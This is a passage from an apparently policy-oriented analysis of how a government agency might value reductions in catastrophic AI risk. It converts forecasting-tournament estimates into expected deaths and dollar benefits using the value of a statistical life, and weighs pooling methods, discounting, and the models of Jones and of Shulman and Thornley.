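For the superforecasters' 2100 figures, *a* is 2.13% and *b* is 0.38%. The lower bound is 0.38% + 0.1 × 1.75%, or about 0.56%, and the upper bound is 2.13%. In a population of 10.3 billion, that is about 57 million to 220 million expected deaths. The AI experts' figures of 12% and 3% give an expected share between 3.9% and 12%, or about 400 million to 1.24 billion deaths.

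To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume a shape for the curve between the two points. It can be a power law, in which the probability falls by the same factor each time the severity doubles. The probability at severity *s* is then *b* × *s*^(−*k*), where *k* is the base-10 logarithm of *a*/*b*, about 0.75 for the superforecasters. The expected share killed is 0.1*a* + *b*(1 − 0.1^(1−*k*))/(1 − *k*), or about 0.88%. The curve can also be a straight line, which makes every death toll between a tenth of the population and everyone equally likely. The table gives the expected share killed and, in brackets, the expected deaths in millions, using a population of 9.7 billion for 2050.

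| Group and deadline | Lower bound | Power law | Straight line | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.10% (10) | 0.18% (18) | 0.42% (40) | 0.73% (71) |
| AI experts, 2050 | 1.5% (145) | 2.3% (220) | 3.2% (315) | 5% (485) |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 0.56% (57) | 0.88% (90) | 1.34% (140) | 2.13% (220) |
| AI experts, 2100 | 3.9% (400) | 5.7% (590) | 8.0% (820) | 12% (1,240) |

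The running example counts only Americans. If the 340 million Americans die in the same proportion as everyone else, the superforecasters' power-law figure for 2100 corresponds to about 3 million expected American deaths, and the experts' to about 19 million.

No evidence settles which shape is right. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants gave AI the highest extinction risk because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. If so, a catastrophe that killed most people would tend to kill the rest, and few would end in between. Sienicki and Sienicki's argument about scattered populations instead supports large disasters that stop short of extinction. The forecasters leaned towards this second view, since extinction makes up a quarter of the experts' ten-percent catastrophes and less than a fifth of the superforecasters'. Their estimates still don't show whether a typical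 non-extinction catastrophe kills 15% of people or 70%.

One more survey question would narrow the bounds considerably. If the superforecasters had also put the chance that at least half of humanity dies at 0.64%, the value on the power-law curve, the bounds would shrink from 0.56–2.13% to 0.66–1.38%, less than half the original width, with no assumption about the curve's shape. An agency that commissioned its own forecasts could ask about several death tolls at little extra cost.

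The bounds also leave out disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity. These need their own estimates, because extending the power law to cover them would produce figures that the two forecasts don't support. The superforecasters' curve would give a 12% chance that AI kills at least 1% of people by 2100, and near certainty that it kills at least six million. Smaller disasters often add few expected deaths compared with the figures in the table. For example, a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people adds only 200,000. Smaller disasters may still matter for a rule, because an agency may be able to do more about them.

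### The published pricing of the tournament forecasts

The forum post on the XPT forecasts is the clearest published attempt to convert these numbers into deaths and then dollars. It multiplies each superforecaster median by a number of deaths, which gives 22.0 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 for the ten-percent catastrophe and 39.3 million for extinction. The writer calls the attempt "not very sophisticated" and had not checked the workings.

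The wider event cannot cause fewer expected deaths than extinction alone, because extinctions are among the ten-percent catastrophes. The estimates show the reverse because they assume that every ten-percent catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, even when everybody dies. The writer says that the figures for the wider event are lower bounds for this reason. The same reversal appears in the dollar values, where a 1% cut in AI extinction risk by 2100 is worth $10.5 billion to the United States and the same proportional cut in the wider risk is worth only $5.9 billion. A reader who looked only at the dollar table could conclude that an agency should prefer the narrower endpoint because it is worth more.

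This reversal appears whenever extinction accounts for more than a tenth of the wider event's probability. In the post's 2050 column it accounts for about 4%, so the wider event has more expected deaths (7.1 million) than extinction (2.9 million).

The two 2100 figures still give the correct lower bound. Their sum is 61.3 million, which counts a tenth of the deaths in each extinction twice. Subtracting that tenth, about 3.9 million, gives the 57 million in the table above. This lower bound is more than two and a half times the post's 22.0 million and requires no new assumption. Under the power law, extinction accounts for only 43% of the superforecasters' expected deaths from AI and 52% of the experts', so an agency that priced extinction alone would leave out roughly half of the expected deaths.

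The post also places every death at the end of its period and uses the population projected for that year. This makes the death counts slightly too high, because a disaster in 2040 would strike a smaller population than one in 2100. It makes the dollar values too low by much more, because earlier deaths are discounted less.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economics study that weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the dangers it creates, also uses the tournament's forecasts. It treats them as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, but warns that they are not necessarily correct. That warning applies more strongly to AI, where the superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts differed more.

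### Pooling forecasts across people

The calculations so far start from group medians, because those are what the post lists. With the individual answers, an analyst could do better by converting each person's forecasts into expected deaths first and pooling afterwards. Take three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | At least 10% die | Extinction | Lower bound on expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
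| A | 1% | 0.9% | 0.91% |
| B | 2% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| C | 10% | 0.4% | 1.36% |
| Median of the column | 2% | 0.4% | 0.91% |
| Mean of the column | 4.33% | 0.44% | 0.83% |

If the analyst pools first and applies the formula to the two medians, 2% and 0.4%, the result is 0.56%. None of the three people holds that pair of estimates, since one number came from B and the other from C. Applying the formula to each person's estimates and then taking the median gives 0.91%. The mean is 0.83% in either order because the bounds are linear in the probabilities. With the power-law curve, the order affects even the mean, so the analyst should convert each person's estimates before pooling.

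Converting estimates to expected deaths before pooling them is also the only way to combine answers to different questions. One person may have estimated the probability of extinction and another the probability of a billion deaths. An analyst can convert both to expected deaths, state the severity assumptions, and then average the results.

The choice of average can affect the result more than any step in the conversion. The mean suits a formula that is linear in probability, and the median resists extreme answers. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. To compute it, the analyst turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* forecasters, and turns the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.04%.

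Some analysts prefer the odds method because it handles shared evidence consistently. If all the forecasters learn the same fact and revise their odds by the same factor, the pooled odds change by that factor too, which the ordinary mean does not guarantee. For an agency that combines several endpoints, however, it matters more that the probabilities add up. If every forecaster's probabilities for extinction and for a non-extinction catastrophe add up to their probability for the ten-percent event, the ordinary means will too, but the results of the other two methods may not.

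Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, shows how much the results of different pooling methods can differ on the same forecasts. He converted 163 tournament forecasts of AI extinction between 2023 and 2100 to constant annual risks and pooled them in several ways. The last two columns below convert his results back into a total risk and into expected deaths at the 2100 population.

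| Pooling method | Annual risk | Risk over 78 years | Expected deaths from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% | 920 million |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% | 103 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 0.43% | 44 million |

The 8.9% is somewhat higher than the average of the forecasters' totals because averaging the annual rates before applying the cap gives extra weight to forecasters whose rates would otherwise add up to more than 100%. The mean also depends heavily on a few forecasters. The highest forecast, an annual risk of 3.19%, is equivalent to about a 92% chance of extinction by 2100 and makes up about a sixth of the mean.

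The geometric methods have the opposite weakness, because very low forecasts can change their results a lot. Seven forecasters, six of them superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Grilo excluded all seven, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive. He supposes that they meant an extremely small number. Replacing the seven zeros with the lowest positive forecast would lower the geometric mean by more than half and the ordinary mean by about 4%. If an agency used the geometric mean of odds, its result would depend on whether a few people entered zero or a number with twelve zeros after the decimal point.

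The highest of these pooled figures is roughly 22 times the lowest. The severity curve is much less uncertain, with an upper bound less than four times the lower bound for either group in 2100. Disagreement among the forecasters is larger still, with Grilo's 95th-percentile forecast 489,000 times his 5th-percentile forecast. The best presentation would probably use the mean as the central estimate, give the median beside it, and state how much of the mean comes from the highest few answers.

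Combining the superforecasters' estimates with the specialists' is also difficult because the two groups did not converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. *Assessing near term accuracy* reports that on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall and both did much better than educated members of the public, so there is little reason to discard either group. The specialists made smaller errors on AI progress, which is a mild reason to give them more weight on AI, but accuracy over three years is weak evidence of accuracy over the rest of the century.

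Weighting the two groups' power-law figures equally would give an expected share of about 3.3%, or 340 million deaths by 2100. That is nearly four times the superforecasters' figure and a little over half of the experts'. Very few participants held a view close to the combined number, so an agency that publishes it should also show the two groups separately.

A group's median estimates for separate causes may also not sum to its median for the total. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear war, biological threats and natural disasters sum to about 0.47%. Such a gap can appear even if each person's estimates are consistent. If three people each see a 3% risk from a different cause and no risk from the others, the median for each cause is zero but the median for the total is 3%. Some of the tournament's gap may also reflect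 causes it didn't ask about separately, and the biological figures come from a separate survey taken after the tournament.

The gap between the total and the sum of the separate causes matters when an agency wants to know what share of all catastrophic risk comes from AI. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% by their 1% total gives AI 38% of extinction risk, while dividing it by the sum gives about 81%. The experts' medians are also hard to divide, because they come from different groups. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction from all causes, based on specialists in every field, but its 12% and 3% for AI come from the AI specialists alone.

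## The case for counting only deaths among people alive today

An agency could multiply its estimate of expected deaths by the VSL and add nothing for future generations or for a loss of human control that killed nobody. People who favour this approach can still think those losses matter. They claim that the deaths alone justify spending far more than governments do now, and that an agency can show this with methods it already uses.

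Counting only deaths among people alive today also has a legal advantage. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US courts have struck down regulations because agencies gave too little consideration to costs and benefits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court indicated that agencies may not impose costs that significantly exceed benefits. An agency could more easily defend an AI rule with an ordinary VSL, which courts already know, than with a dollar value for people who may never exist.

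### From a century's risk to a decade's budget

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates of the risk from three possible causes over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people, the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

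Ord's 10% estimate for AI includes outcomes that kill nobody, so treating all of it as the probability of an event that kills five billion people overstates the expected deaths. The error matters less because the 17% is used only to show that there is plenty of risk to reduce, and is not part of the cost-benefit calculation.

The calculation itself needs a cost and a reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley list measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms control and research on making AI systems do what people intend. They project that the whole list would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

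1. A 0.1-point cut in the chance of the event lowers each American's risk of death by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays every cost at the start and every benefit arrives at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% reduces $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

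Even with the lowest VSL and highest discount rate considered, the benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction. With that estimate, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, over twenty times the cost. If an agency repeated the original 0.1-point calculation with today's VSL of $13.7 million and population of 340 million, the benefit would be about $1.3 trillion at a 7% discount rate.

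Some of the people saved in 2035 would be children born after 2025. People alive in 2025 would account for about 80% of the American years of life saved. Counting only those years reduces the benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The margin is smaller if the analyst prices years of healthy life, as health economists often do. At $100,000 per year, the package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At the older benchmark of $50,000, it would be worth about half that and would fail the cost-benefit test as a whole, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass.

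AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the $319.6 billion in items they price individually. Most of the rest would go to defences against pandemics, including a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. They do not divide the 0.1 points among the three causes, so an agency could not cite the package's overall ratio in support of an AI rule. It could instead calculate how much the AI spending alone would have to reduce risk. On the most conservative assumptions above, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a five-billion-death event by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

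### The democratic reason for leaving out future generations

Longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue for the same measures on different grounds. Many hold that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley object to governments using this premise because it would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a minuscule reduction in the risk of that loss. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut spending on things such as Social Security and medical care to fund this. Voters would not keep such a government in office, and Shulman and Thornley think it would also be wrong to impose the policy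 on them.

Cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it is based on what citizens would themselves pay. Shulman and Thornley add that it would achieve almost as much safety as counting future generations would, because the most promising measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each additional measure has less risk left to remove. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and a 10% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point of risk if the government takes no other measure, but only a quarter of a point if the government has already halved the other.

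The analysis can still take future people into account by counting what people alive today would pay on their behalf. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-run prospects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group might survive a disaster. The benefit is satisfying a moral commitment that living citizens hold, and agencies have occasionally priced such commitments before. The Justice Department, for example, once appealed to what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay for wheelchair access.

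This is a good argument against giving future generations overwhelming weight, but a much weaker one against giving them a little weight, since a policy that valued them modestly would not bankrupt anybody. It also does not settle how an agency would measure the $5.

### How much of national income is worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates what share of its income a society should devote to making AI safer, rather than testing a list of measures. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He also notes that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

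His model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption now and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction some years ahead. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. Writing *s* for the share of income spent on safety, Jones rearranges this rule into:

**s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

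Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Risk is the remaining probability of extinction. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. For an average American, that is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so spending should be a little under 2% of income.

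That is a rough minimum. For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk falls quickly with spending at first, then levels off at a floor that no amount of spending can lower. The table gives his baseline assumptions and the optimal annual spending, as a share of GDP, when he changes one of them. Under the baseline assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP.

| Assumption | Baseline | Optimal spending with a lower value | Optimal spending with a higher value |
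|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 8.3% (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (20%) | 20.8% (80%) |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% (20%) | 12.5% (80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

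The baseline result satisfies the condition. Spending 15.8% of income makes the left-hand side 0.158/0.842, or about 0.19. On the right-hand side, effectiveness has risen to 0.275 and the remaining risk has fallen to 0.67%. The value of life has dropped from 180 to a little over 100 because in a decade people will have fewer years left to live, they discount the future slightly, and a dollar matters more to someone who has given up a sixth of their consumption. The product of these three numbers is also about 0.19.

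These figures exclude any value for future generations. When Jones adds a single future generation the size of the present one, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. That burden is very large but finite, and it comes from a much milder premise than the one Shulman and Thornley reject.

He also ran ten million simulations with the assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of all runs, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it.

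Jones's claims became more cautious during 2025, although his estimates did not change. In a January 2025 draft, he wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March this had become "could be optimal", although the 15.8% and the 8.3% were unchanged. The University of Chicago Press has since published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In the abstract, Jones repeats the March conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios. In slides from August 2025, he described a smaller amount, $100 billion or a third of 1% of GDP, as "straightforward to justify". In a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he returned to 1% or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

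### A survey about two outcomes and a model with one

Jones cites the AI Impacts survey, whose medians of 5% and 10% cover disempowerment as well as extinction, to show that experts take the danger seriously. The only bad outcome in his model is that everyone dies and all future enjoyment ends, so the model prices any part of the 5% that represents disempowerment as if it were extinction.

Jones might reply that his baseline risk of 1% is only a fifth of the survey's median of 5%, so most of the 5% could be something other than death. But the two figures also cover different periods. One version of the survey question covered a hundred years, and a 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade. If all of that is extinction risk, Jones's model recommends spending 8.3% of national income. If only a fifth of it is, the ten-year risk is 0.1%, and Jones calculates that the best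 amount to spend is nothing. The model's recommendation could therefore depend on how respondents divided the risk between death and disempowerment, which the survey did not measure.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises a related question in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* about existential catastrophes "not ending in death", such as mass unemployment or the concentration of economic and political power. The model does not account for these outcomes.

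The spending that Jones's model recommends also depends heavily on which forecast is used. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, his approximation implies that spending falls to zero once the ten-year risk of extinction drops below about a third of 1%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of AI extinction by 2050 at 0.03%, below that threshold, while AI experts put it at 1.1%, above it. An analyst who used the superforecasters' estimate would therefore recommend no safety spending. But that result applies only to spending as effective as Jones assumes, and a cheap rule that reduced risk more per dollar could still be worth adopting.

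### American lives or everyone's

A disaster that killed five billion people would kill mostly people outside the United States, and the budget office has twice in three years changed its instructions on whether to count them. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, now back in force, an agency should focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents. It can still report a global figure, but separately from the total that officials compare with the cost. The 2023 version let agencies include effects on people abroad in the main analysis in some circumstances, for instance when doing so would encourage other countries to regulate the same problem.

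Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if everybody faces the same risk, counting only American deaths leaves out about 24 of every 25. In the running example, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction is worth $4.66 trillion for Americans alone and about $112 trillion if every life in the world is valued at the American VSL. Few economists would apply that VSL everywhere, since people in poorer countries pay less for safety. If VSLs were proportional to income, the global total would be closer to four times the domestic one, because the United States produces about a quarter of world output.

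Shulman and Thornley leave foreigners out of their main calculation, which makes their result more persuasive to an agency that must also exclude them. They think there is a good case for including foreigners, and note that the Biden administration did so in the social cost of carbon, its estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide emissions. They also show that a purely national count could reject a measure worth taking jointly. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail on their conservative estimate of $646 billion in benefits to Americans, but it would be well worth the cost to a group of countries that shared it.

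Countries may prefer to let others pay for protection against a global catastrophe. Chevalier (2025) makes this point with asteroids in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones. A government that deflects an asteroid protects foreigners as well as its own citizens, much as it would by preventing an AI disaster. She estimates that US planetary defence has cost at most about $3 billion since 2015 and has cut the chance of an asteroid destroying the American population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per expected American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

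Her figure is rough, and she allows that the true implied value may be higher. It reflects what governments spend, which may differ from what citizens would pay if they understood the risk. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not monitor asteroids at all. Free-riding or public misjudgment of very small probabilities might explain the low spending. People may also not value everyone's survival at the sum of the individual VSLs, which would undermine the multiplication itself and needs separate treatment.

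### The running example with the tournament's forecasts

An agency can apply this method to the forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters. Their answers imply that AI will kill an expected 0.56% to 2.13% of humanity by 2100, depending on how many people die in disasters short of extinction. If a rule removed a tenth of that risk at every level of severity, and Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, it would prevent between 190,000 and 724,000 expected American deaths. At $13.7 million each, preventing those deaths would be worth $2.6 trillion to $9.9 trillion before discounting.

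| When the deaths would otherwise occur | Discount rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Any | $2.6 trillion | $9.9 trillion |
| Evenly over the next 75 years | 3% | $1.03 trillion | $3.93 trillion |
| Evenly over the next 75 years | 7% | $0.49 trillion | $1.88 trillion |
| All in 75 years' time | 3% | $0.28 trillion | $1.08 trillion |
| All in 75 years' time | 7% | $16 billion | $62 billion |

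The upper bound is about 3.8 times the lower bound in every row, entirely because of uncertainty about the endpoint. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% divides the benefit by about 17 if all the deaths come in 75 years, but only by about 2 if they are spread evenly. The superforecasters put roughly a third of their ten-percent risk before 2050, which is close to an even spread. With that timing, the endpoint matters more than the choice between the two official rates. An analyst who placed every death in 2100, as the forum post on the tournament did, would reach the opposite conclusion.

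The choice of forecasters affects the estimate more than either of these. Under the AI experts' range of 3.9% to 12%, the same rule would be worth about $18 trillion to $56 trillion before discounting.

The last two rows also raise the question of who counts as alive today. Americans now over thirty have little chance of reaching 2100, so most of those killed by a disaster that year would be people not yet born. If an agency excluded them, the benefit in those rows would shrink to a small fraction of its size. That would be odd, because analysts of an ordinary long-lived rule count whoever would be there when the hazard strikes. The more sensible version counts everyone who would die, whenever they were born, and leaves out only the people whom the disaster would prevent from ever existing. For a catastrophe in the next decade, the two versions differ by only about a fifth, based on the 80%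 figure above.

### The risk reduction is a guess

All of these sums assume a risk reduction that nobody has measured for any AI rule. In his baseline, Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, but he offers no evidence for that figure. His simulations cover everything from no effect to almost complete success, but he chose those ranges too, so the 8.1% average partly depends on his choices.

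Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk with a thought experiment. Imagine a vast number of worlds like ours that differ in everything we are unsure about, in proportion to the evidence. They claim that their measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand, though they admit that a full defence would take more space than they have. Their argument for pandemics is stronger. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a disease that bad has come along about once a century. Cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. This calculation doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event, but a similar one for AI would, because AI has no comparable record of disasters.

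An agency can avoid part of the problem with break-even analysis. Take a rule that costs $10 billion in present value. If the superforecasters are right and their risk is spread evenly over 75 years, the rule breaks even by removing 0.2% of that risk at the lower bound and a 7% discount rate, or about 0.03% at the upper bound and a 3% rate. The threshold rises to about 6% only if all the deaths come 75 years from now, with the lower bound and the 7% rate. Officials can judge whether a testing requirement would remove more than 0.2% of the risk without a precise estimate.

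The drawback of the low threshold is that almost any cheap rule with a plausible story behind it will clear it. Break-even analysis can show that a $10 billion rule is not absurd. To judge whether that rule is better than another at the same cost, the agency also needs evidence about how the two rules work.

A rule might also increase the risk. The same commenter observed that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Chevalier argues that if the United States restrained its own developers, countries with more to gain from AI's immediate economic benefits might take greater risks. The agency therefore has to weigh the chance that a rule reduces the risk against the chance that it increases it before pricing the benefit. If a licensing rule had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected cut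 would be one-fiftieth, and the benefit would be a fifth of the amounts in the table. If the two chances were equal, the expected benefit would be zero.

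## Whether the value of a statistical life holds when everyone is at risk

The totals in the last section multiply expected deaths by a VSL that economists estimated from small changes in individual risk. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, call the VSL a "local measure". It does not show what anyone would pay to escape certain death, and it may not add up consistently across a whole population. The VSL might therefore be wrong for pricing an AI catastrophe, either because the rule changes each person's own risk by too much or because deaths count differently when everybody dies in the same event.

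### How large a change in risk the VSL can price

The running example's 0.1-point cut in the chance of extinction implies a payment of $13,700 a person. A 1-point cut implies $137,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). A 10-point cut implies $1.37 million, more than most people own.

The same arithmetic values the death of every American at $4.66 quadrillion, or about 160 years of US GDP. Americans could not pay that much, so it cannot be what they would give up to prevent certain extinction, and using it to value a very large cut in risk would be wrong. But the running example uses only a thousandth of that sum, about 16% of one year's GDP, and being unable to pay the full sum does not show that the smaller amount is wrong.

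A simple model shows where the two come apart. Take someone who will have $3 million to spend over the rest of their life, whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, and whose VSL is $13.7 million. Writing *W* for the $3 million, *V* for the VSL and *p* for the risk, the most this person would pay to remove the risk is:

**W × (1 − e^(−pV/W))**

This is almost exactly *p* × *V*, the agency's usual calculation, when *p* is small, and it never exceeds *W* however large *p* gets. The least the person would accept to take on the risk is instead W × (e^(pV/(W(1−p))) − 1), which has no upper limit.

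| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $13,700 | $13,670 | $13,750 |
| 1% | $137,000 | $134,000 | $142,000 |
| 10% | $1.37 million | $1.10 million | $1.98 million |
| 50% | $6.85 million | $2.69 million | $286 million |

The model's VSL is about 4.6 times lifetime spending, within the range of 3 to 10 that Martin and Pindyck give for most studies. A person more averse to losing income would fall below the straight line sooner. With a risk aversion of 2 instead of the logarithm's 1, they would pay about 4% less than the VSL figure for a 1-point cut in risk and 31% less for a 10-point cut.

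Martin and Pindyck suggest that an individual or society might pay more than the VSL to avoid certain death. Society might pay that much to save one person, but people could not pay it for themselves if their VSL is already several times everything they will ever spend. The same limit applies to extinction, because everyone is at risk and no outsiders can contribute.

This literature has little direct evidence on how people's valuations change with the size of the risk. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) describes asking an expert what he would pay to avoid risks of death between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000. His answers were within a factor of two of a linear relationship between payment and risk, with a median value of $20 million per statistical life. He was one person answering hypothetical questions, and a factor of two is a wide margin.

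### Paying for safety and being paid for danger

Agencies normally use willingness to pay, which treats the public as buying a reduction in risk. Someone who thinks AI developers have no right to endanger the public could argue for willingness to accept, the sum people would demand before agreeing to the risk. In the table, the two figures are nearly the same at a 0.1% risk of death, but at 50% willingness to accept is a hundred times willingness to pay. No sum would be enough for people to accept certain death.

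People's answers can diverge at much smaller risks than the model predicts. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment by Chanel and Chichilnisky, who offered subjects $220,000 to swallow one pill from a billion, one of which was deadly. About half refused. At a VSL of $13.7 million, a one-in-a-billion risk is worth a little over a cent, so the refusers turned down about 16 million times that amount. A short car journey carries a larger risk, and presumably most of them travelled by car without being paid to. Their refusal probably reflects a dislike of choosing to gamble with death more than a stable price for the risk. An agency that based a VSL on such answers would get $220 trillion or more per life and could justify almost any rule.

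### Whether it matters that everyone dies together

A purely selfish person has no reason to care whether they die alone or with everyone else. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) sets this out formally. If *M* is the chance of extinction in a given period and *m* is the chance of dying individually when humanity survives, a person's chance of dying is *M* + (1 − *M*)*m*. Only this total matters to them, so a 1-in-1,000 cut in extinction risk is worth the same as a 1-in-1,000 cut in the risk of a fatal accident. On this view, the ordinary VSL applies unchanged to extinction risk.

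But people's concern for others could raise or lower the value of a statistical life. In Martin and Pindyck's framework, death is not a total loss, partly because people leave money to their children. Extinction kills the children too, which makes each death worse. However, part of what people would ordinarily pay to avoid a death may be to spare others grief, and extinction leaves nobody to grieve, which could lower the value.

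The physicist Adrian Kent argues in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that deaths in a single catastrophe should count for at least as much as the same number of separate deaths. He examined a claim that a particle collider on Long Island was safe because its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million. Multiplied by six billion people, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent assumes that society is averse to risk and that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad as one. On those assumptions, running the collider with a risk that high would be at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people, which no government would have authorised. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population.

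Kent is right that the multiplication is legitimate, but his case for giving shared deaths extra weight is weaker. He derives that weight from the principles that explain why people buy insurance, not from measurements of their preferences about deaths. The extra weight could also lead an agency to choose a programme that saves fewer lives. Suppose the agency can fund only one of two programmes. One lowers everybody's risk of dying in a shared disaster by 10 in 100,000, and the other lowers everybody's risk of dying separately by 12 in 100,000. An agency that counted shared deaths one and a half times would choose the first, and every citizen would be more likely to die than under the second.

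An evolutionary argument supports Kent. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a population can make up for individual deaths by having children but cannot do so after extinction. They cite work by Robson and Samuelson showing that evolution should therefore favour more aversion to shared risks than to equal individual ones. This may explain an instinct, but it does not give an agency a value to use. Government spending suggests the opposite, since Chevalier's estimate for asteroid defence implied about a tenth of the usual value per American life. With the arguments divided, the neutral course is to count each death once and show officials any additional loss from extinction, such as the loss of future generations, as a separate item.

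### Catastrophes that destroy income as well as lives

Martin and Pindyck modeled two kinds of random catastrophe. One permanently lowers everyone's consumption, and the other kills a random share of the population without affecting what the survivors consume. For the second kind, they had in mind something like the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919, which killed 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but barely reduced GDP. A disaster that killed a large part of the population, however, might also severely damage the economy for the survivors. Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of removing a threat as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to remove it.

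To compare the two kinds, they use the VSL to find the drop in consumption that is as bad as the deaths, because the obvious ways to express death as lost consumption fail. In the usual utility functions, satisfaction falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so treating death as zero consumption makes it infinitely bad. Treating death as the loss of the satisfaction the person would have had can make it too mild. In one of their examples, dying lowers a person's welfare by 1 unit and living on a quarter of normal consumption lowers it by 3, although most people would far rather be poor than dead.

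They defend this use by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each individual only a small probability of dying. If a pandemic that kills 5% of people has a 2% chance of occurring in a given year, each person's annual risk is 0.1%, the same as in the running example. Under moderate assumptions, society would give up more than 10% of consumption to end the threat of pandemics. A good part of that amount is due to the separate danger of economic collapse, because people who might become poor anyway have more to fear from a further shock.

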